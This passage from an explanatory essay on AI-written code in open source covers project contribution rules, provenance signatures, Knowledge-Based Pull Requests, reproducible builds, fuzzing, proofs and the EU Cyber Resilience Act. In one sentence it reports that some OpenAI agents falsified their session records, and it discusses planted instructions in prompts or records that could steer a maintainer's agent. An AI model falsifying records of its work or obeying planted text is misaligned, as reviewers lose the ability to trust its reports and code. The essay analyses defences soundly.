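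Bassi also describes a comment by a manager as a thinly veiled threat to withdraw resources. The director and the manager had the same employer, but Bassi says he doesn't know whether the director was acting on instructions. Bassi's account is that of an angry person who strongly dislikes AI, and the director may simply have been worried about losing support that GNOME needs.

The dispute shows why a project can find it hard to adopt even a rule that its parts are free to replace. Two months earlier, Jordan Petridis, another GNOME developer, had argued in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want* (2026) that such policies exist to shape social norms. If that is right, letting each GNOME project opt out would not have ended the disagreement, because people were also arguing about what GNOME should consider normal.

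### Limits on who may submit

Some projects restrict who can submit code rather than which tools contributors use. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. The project also keeps a public list of people who have submitted bad AI-generated work. It blocks further contributions from anyone on the list, which other projects can also consult.

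Vouching is harder to get around than a blocklist. Someone on a blocklist can open a new account, but under a vouching scheme the new account has no access until a maintainer approves it. If other projects rely on either kind of list, a careless denunciation could shut an honest newcomer out of several projects, and an undeserved endorsement could help a saboteur enter them. Jia Tan could easily have found someone at xz to vouch for him.

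Ladybird, a web browser project, accepts code changes only from its maintainers. The repository for OpenAI's coding agent Codex takes no outside code either, on the grounds that writing code is "comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself". This makes sense if the hard part is deciding what to change, in which case an outsider's bug report may be more useful than a patch.

GitHub now lets any project impose similar limits. Maintainers can turn off pull requests, or they can cap how many a person without write access may have open at once, with exemptions for people they trust. A cap stops one account from flooding a project, but it doesn't limit the total. With a cap of three, a hundred strangers could still have 300 pull requests open, and each could submit another as soon as a maintainer closed one.

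### One correct fix under different rules

Suppose a newcomer finds that a program crashes when it opens an empty file. An agent writes an eight-line fix and a test, both correct, and the newcomer submits them without mentioning AI. What happens to the submission depends on the project's rules and on whether the maintainers find out that an agent wrote it.

| Rule | Nobody suspects AI | The newcomer admits using AI when asked |
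|---|---|---|
| Zig's ban | Maintainers review it and may merge it | They reject it |
| QEMU's limited permission | Maintainers review it and may merge it | They may accept it with a label, because it is small |
| Rust's conditions | Maintainers review it and may merge it | They may close it, because the newcomer neither disclosed AI use nor arranged the change in advance |
| Python's optional disclosure | Maintainers review it and may merge it | They review it and may merge it |
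| GitHub's cap | It goes to review if the newcomer is under the limit | The same |
| Ghostty's vouching | The project closes it automatically | The same, until a maintainer vouches for the newcomer |
| Ladybird's closed contribution | The project doesn't accept it | The same |

The bans and disclosure rules affect this case only if the newcomer is honest or the maintainers become suspicious. Zig might merge the fix if the newcomer lied about using AI, but not if they told the truth. If Zig rejected the fix, its users would still need one for the crash, and a maintainer who had read the AI's eight lines might struggle to write a different solution. Ghostty and Ladybird would turn the newcomer away even if no AI had been involved.

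If the same patch also contained a hidden backdoor, the rules of Zig, QEMU, Rust and Python would all leave it to reviewers to find. Ladybird's rule would keep the patch out, but would not stop a maintainer from adding a backdoor.

### Whether policies change what people do

A study of GitHub by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that adopting an AI policy was associated with more disclosure of AI use and more extensive exchanges during review.

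A policy probably causes some disclosure, if only because people answer a question on a form. But projects often write a policy because AI submissions are increasing, which would produce more disclosures anyway. Suppose a project receives 20 AI-assisted pull requests a month and contributors disclose five of them. If AI use doubles and the project responds with a policy, disclosures will rise to ten even if contributors are no more likely to disclose than before.

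The longer exchanges also have several possible explanations. Reviewers might ask more questions because a contributor disclosed AI use, or because the patches had become larger or worse. Maintainers who write a policy may also have become more careful at the same time for other reasons. A longer review isn't necessarily a better one, since the maintainer could be repeatedly asking for an explanation that the contributor can't give.

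A more convincing study would compare each project with similar ones that had not yet adopted a policy, and check whether disclosure was already rising before the policy. It would also need the number of undisclosed AI-assisted patches, which is hard to obtain. Policies also keep changing. Hora and colleagues tracked the history of 92 dedicated policy files and found that maintainers had revised about half of them. Only eight of the 92 dated from before 2026.

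Agents often don't look for the rules. Researchers at Peking University gave four agent setups 106 issues from 49 projects with AI policies and found that the agents retrieved the policy only 3.5% of the time. Contributors could fix this by telling their agents to read the policy first, but those who do would probably have followed it anyway.

There is even less evidence about closing contribution. Treude and Baltes found no measurements of whether restricting pull requests improves review. They plan to compare projects that restricted them with similar ones that didn't, but GitHub's public data show only a project's current settings, not when it changed them.

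### The costs of closing contribution

A project that accepts no outside code immediately loses some good fixes and may also lose its future maintainers. Treude and Baltes cite earlier research in which code review spread knowledge among developers, and in which project owners decided whom to trust by watching newcomers' public work. A closed project has fewer opportunities to spread knowledge and assess newcomers in these ways.

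The loss could take years to appear. Suppose a project loses two maintainers a year, and one in 200 first-time contributors eventually becomes a maintainer. It needs about 400 first-time contributors a year to replace them. If it closes to outside contributions, it has to find replacements another way, such as by hiring them or mentoring people it already knows. A company can do this more easily than a volunteer project. If it finds no replacements, the remaining maintainers each have more work and nobody to take over, the situation that led Lasse Collin to depend on a stranger.

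ezyang, who recommends giving strangers only one chance at a maintainer's attention, admits that this makes it harder to start a career in open source: "I'm pulling up the ladder… but you also have stilts now." The stilts are AI agents that can answer a beginner's questions with endless patience. They may help someone learn the code, but they can't give that person a record of working with the maintainers.

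Leaving contribution open can also drive reviewers away, as Lorenzo Stoakes's case shows, but closing it completely is probably excessive for many projects. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), the study by Afroz and colleagues, estimated that the 294 projects it covered together received about 520 extra pull requests a week after AI tools arrived, or fewer than two per project on average. A few projects probably received far more than that, and they have the best case for closing, at least for a while. The project behind PocketBase, a small database program, described its closure as temporary and invited outsiders to open an issue with a link to their code instead.

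Outsiders could also submit prompts instead of code. Alejandro Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, has suggested that maintainers refine a contributor's prompt and have their own agent write the change. Treude and Baltes found no project doing this. Maintainers could choose the model and control how it ran, but they would be giving a stranger's text to their own agent, so someone would have to check the prompt for planted instructions as well as read the code.

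## What signatures, build records and proofs can establish

Most rules about AI-written code work only if contributors tell the truth. Technical records can be harder to fake than a promise. Developers use the word provenance for the record of who or what made a change, with which tools, and how it became the released program. People expect it to settle four different questions:

- Who submitted the change?
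- What produced it?
- Does the released program match the code that people reviewed?
- Is the code sound?

A project can answer one of these questions very well and have no answer to the others. Suppose the engineer who wants a power-saving mode in her company's wireless driver has an agent write the patch, then sends it to the Linux developers.

### Who submitted the change

The engineer's sign-off is plain text, so anyone could type her name. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. She keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Her software uses the private key to compute a signature from the patch, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the patch. The check fails if even one character of the patch has changed.

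A valid signature shows that a developer's key was used, but not that the developer read the patch. An agent on the developer's computer could also sign if it had access to the key.

Her signature also doesn't reach users, because the wireless maintainer turns her email into a new entry in his own tree, and her signature doesn't cover that entry. A public archive does keep the email. Maintainers sign the batches of changes they ask Torvalds to pull, and Torvalds signs the release. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* traces the emphasis on developers' keys to 2011, when attackers compromised core kernel.org systems. Since then, the administrators have assumed that any part of the infrastructure could be compromised at any time, and they want people to trust developers rather than the servers that host the code.

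Signatures also have a technical weakness, though a stolen key is probably the more pressing danger. Git, which stores the history of Linux and most other projects, identifies content by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from it, and a signature depends on that hash. Many projects still use an old hash, SHA-1, for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same fingerprint. The Git developer Patrick Steinhardt, whose remarks appear in LWN's *Weekly Edition for February 12, 2026*, said that people might notice source code altered to produce such a match, but would be less likely to notice an altered firmware file, which nobody can read. Git has supported a stronger hash since October 2020.

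A key is useful only if people know whose it is. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* describes the kernel's current system, a "web of trust" in which two other kernel developers must sign a newcomer's key. Konstantin Ryabitsev maintains the collection of keys by hand, which is a lot of work for one project and would be hard to repeat for thousands. The system also makes public who has vouched for whom.

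The Linux Foundation's decentralised trust group has proposed a replacement. A community such as the kernel project would issue credentials to its members, at most one per person. Two developers who know each other would exchange signed statements saying so. A developer could then use a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving one fact without revealing others, to show that they are a real person without giving their name. They could also replace a lost key and keep the same identity.

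Greg Kroah-Hartman helped present the project in February 2026, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026*. In October, Reed, Gore and Montgomery proposed in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (2026) that kernel.org adopt it, and described their software as ready. All three work for organisations involved in developing it.

The limit of one credential per person would make it harder to invent supporters, as someone apparently did to pressure xz's maintainer. It would not stop a patient attacker who used their own identity. Affinidi, the company building the system, criticises the existing web of trust for the same weakness.

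The relationship statements may also be easy to collect. At a one-day event in February, about 200 people used the technology to form more than 650 connections, or at least six each on average. Someone could get six genuine credentials by meeting six developers at a conference, without having any record of good work. The proposal also lets an AI agent handle credentials on its owner's behalf, so a valid credential wouldn't show whether a person or an agent had used it.

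### What produced it

The engineer's agent can save a record of its session, including her instructions, the files it read, the commands it ran and the results. A reviewer could learn much more from this record than from an Assisted-by tag, such as whether the agent ran the tests and whether it had read a web page that might have contained planted instructions.

But the engineer supplies the record and could edit it or leave out a session. If her software signed and dated the record as soon as the session ended, a reviewer could detect later edits but not missing sessions. The company that runs the model could also sign its own copy. That copy would be better evidence of which model wrote the text, but it wouldn't cover anything she changed by hand afterwards. The agent may also falsify the record, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

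Even an accurate record can be almost useless to a busy maintainer. Zhang and Sun warn that raw records contain abandoned ideas, passwords, private details and text from untrusted sources, and may be too long to read. They cite an analysis of about 6,000 real sessions in which users committed only 44% of the code that agents produced. Much of a typical record would therefore concern code that isn't in the patch.

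### Knowledge-Based Pull Requests

In June 2026, Zhang and Sun proposed using these records differently. In a Knowledge-Based Pull Request, the contributor's code, tests and session record help the project decide what to build, but the project writes the code itself:

1. The contributor uses an agent to explore a problem, write a change and test it.
2. A second agent turns the cleaned record, code and test results into a package. This describes the need, the evidence and the approaches that the contributor rejected.
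3. Another agent presents the package in the form that the project prefers, such as a design memo or a list of risks.
4. The contributor corrects the package, removes private material and takes responsibility for its claims.
5. Maintainers decide whether they want the change.
6. If they do, the project's own agent writes new code under the project's rules.
7. Maintainers review and test that code in the usual way.

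For the wireless driver, the maintainers would receive the engineer's power measurements and an explanation of what hadn't worked. They could turn down the idea without reading any code, or accept the idea but reject her way of doing it.

Nobody would merge her code, so a backdoor in it would not enter the kernel directly. It might enter indirectly if the project let its agent consult her version, since agents sometimes copy flaws from code they have seen. Planted instructions could also survive the cleaning, a problem Zhang and Sun acknowledge is unsolved. And if one agent rewrote every outside contribution from scratch, its blind spots would affect all of them.

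Zhang and Sun have tested only the packaging. They made packages from seven small pull requests that projects had already merged, and scored the results themselves. All seven packages got full marks for linking claims to evidence. None of the ordinary summaries did, but they contained only a title, a description and a list of files, so the comparison means little. Six packages seemed to contain enough information to recreate the change. The seventh was for an automatic update to a list of plugins, where a summary couldn't replace the list itself.

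They also inserted fake malicious code into each contribution, and the method identified it as illegitimate in all seven packages. But the test software had already labelled the code that way, so this does not show whether the method would catch a real attack. No maintainers took part, and no agent rewrote any of the changes.

The proposal adds work for everyone, and Zhang and Sun think it is probably too much for small fixes. Contributors would also lose authorship of the final code, so projects would need another way to credit them. A fair trial would compare the packages with a good ordinary template that has fields for reasons, tests and risks. If maintainers did as well with the template, the extra agents wouldn't be worth the added work.

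### Whether the released program matches the reviewed code

Reviewers read source code, but most users install a program that someone else compiled from it. An attacker who controls the machine that compiles the program could add a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source.

A build attestation is a signed statement of which source a build system used, what instructions it followed and the hash of the file it produced. The SLSA framework grades these statements. Build level 1 requires the record to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from interfering with one another and to keep the signing key away from the project's own build steps.

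Sigstore is a free service that lets developers sign software without having to guard a signing key for years. The build service proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate valid for only a few minutes. The build service then signs the file, and the signature goes into a public log that nobody can rewrite without detection. Users can check the signature long after the certificate has expired, and developers can search the log for signatures they didn't expect.

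Attestations could have helped protect users after publishing tokens were stolen at Nx and Cline. A thief with only a token can upload a package but can't make the project's build service sign an attestation for it, so users who required one would have rejected the package. If the thief can alter the project's release workflow, the build service will issue a genuine attestation for a harmful package.

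**Reproducible builds** reduce the need to trust one build service. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets an identical file, bit for bit. Several organisations can then build the program separately and compare hashes. Developers first have to remove accidental differences that come from details such as the build time or machine name. A Linux build may also create a new key to sign its drivers, which makes every copy different unless the builder changes that setting.

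A matching build only shows that the program came from the stated source. Distributions that rebuilt the bad xz release would have reproduced its backdoor, because part of it was in the package they built from. They also needed to compare that package with the public source code.

If everyone uses the same tampered compiler, as in Thompson's lecture, their builds will match too. In the 2000s, David A. Wheeler developed a check for this called diverse double-compiling. Someone compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler and its build is reproducible, the final file should match the one the suspect compiler produces from that source. The check misses tampering only if the unrelated compiler contains a compatible backdoor.

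### Whether the code is sound

None of these records would show that the power-saving patch lets a nearby attacker crash the machine. Someone has to examine the code or test it, and some tests work equally well whether or not the author is honest.

Ordinary tests try particular cases, while property-based tests check a general rule on many generated inputs. One such rule is that a function that draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values should never return a negative one.

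Anthropic had an agent write tests of this kind for more than 100 popular Python packages. In its published example, the agent found a real bug in the numerical library NumPy but proposed the wrong fix. Anthropic's researchers traced the bug to an unstable calculation and corrected that instead. An agent can therefore write a good test without understanding the bug it finds.

Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs to find those that crash it. A fuzzer for the wireless driver could send it millions of malformed radio messages while a second tool checked for memory errors that don't cause a crash. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors when it used Claude to look for unknown vulnerabilities, because these errors are relatively easy to confirm this way. Logic errors are harder to confirm because the program keeps working. For example, a driver that accepted messages from the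 wrong device might run throughout the test without a crash or memory error.

Fuzzing is also poor at finding a backdoor that activates only when it receives a secret value. If the secret were a random 64-bit number, a fuzzer guessing blindly a million times a second would need about 290,000 years on average to find it.

A formal proof can show that, for every possible input, a program meets its specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step of the proof. An untrusted agent can write the proof, because the checker will reject a faulty one whoever wrote it.

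Even with a proof, people have to trust the checker, the compiler and the hardware, and above all they have to read the specification. Even if the driver is proved never to crash, it could still send every password to a stranger. A proof may also cover only part of a program. A post on kirancodes.me describes a crash in lean-zip, a compression program with proofs of its compression and decompression code. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes made the program run out of memory. The fault was in the code that reads the archive's layout, and nobody had proved that code correct.

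Proofs may also describe a simplified model of a system rather than the code that runs. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, proved that in a model of its system every accepted transaction could pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks of manual work in July 2025. The company now says it wouldn't be surprised if agents could do more than 95% of such a proof, but it hasn't reported repeating the work with them.

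Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that people have used these tools to verify operating systems, compilers and encryption libraries. It also found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to direct it. Making proofs easier to produce would help most with small pieces of code that have a clear purpose, such as a decompression routine. For much of a wireless driver, a specification would have to describe the chip's behaviour, and any mistake in that description would carry over into the proof.

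### What a user could verify about the patch

Suppose the maintainers accept the engineer's patch and a Linux vendor includes it in an update. A determined user could check that Torvalds had signed the first release containing the patch, and that the vendor's build service had produced the installed kernel from a particular version of the vendor's source. If the vendor's builds were reproducible, other people could confirm the kernel's origin by rebuilding it from that source and getting an identical file. The user could also read the patch, find the public discussion of it and rerun the tests. If someone had published a proof about the driver, the user could run the proof checker on it.

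The user could not verify that the engineer had read what her agent wrote, or that the reviewers had read it carefully. A session record, if she had provided one, would be only as reliable as the software that kept it. Torvalds's signature wouldn't cover the vendor's changes. Most people will never make these checks and will rely on their update software to verify the vendor's signature. The records may be more useful after someone finds a flaw, because the vendor can use them to work out which releases contain it.

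### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act places legal duties on companies that sell software, or devices that contain it, in the European Union. A router maker that ships the wireless driver would be responsible for the security of its router, even though it wrote neither the patch nor most of the kernel.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for an incident. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026) notes that these duties also cover products already on the market.

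The Act (text on EUR-Lex) counts an incident as severe if it has put malicious code into a product or could do so. A manufacturer that found a backdoor planted in its product might therefore have to report it before anyone had exploited it.

The rest of the manufacturers' duties apply from 11 December 2027. According to DataGuidance, they must assess their products' security risks, have policies for handling vulnerabilities, and exercise due diligence when they use other people's components. These duties could give them a reason to ask for build attestations or pay for code review. In September, Fermigier wrote that there was still no scheme for certifying the security of free software under the Act, and no official technical standards.

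The Act is more lenient towards open-source developers. According to the European Commission, it doesn't apply to people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for, and it generally doesn't cover free software that its makers don't earn money from. It creates a separate category, the open-source steward, for organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to the extent that it helps develop the software. Stewards can't be fined for breaking these rules.

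Stewards' duties don't apply until 11 December 2027, and *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirms that this includes their reporting duties. Kroah-Hartman welcomed the extra time to prepare the kernel's tools, though he said many developers had been ready to start.

Maintainers may be affected by the Act sooner. According to OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026), a manufacturer may trace an exploited flaw to an open-source component and ask its maintainers for help. The manufacturer remains responsible for the report, but if 50 companies used the same library, its one volunteer maintainer could receive 50 urgent requests in a day.

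The Act also lets anyone voluntarily report near misses. A project that caught a malicious patch before merging it could report the attempt, which would help fill a large gap in the public record. ENISA's reporting platform doesn't accept voluntary reports yet.
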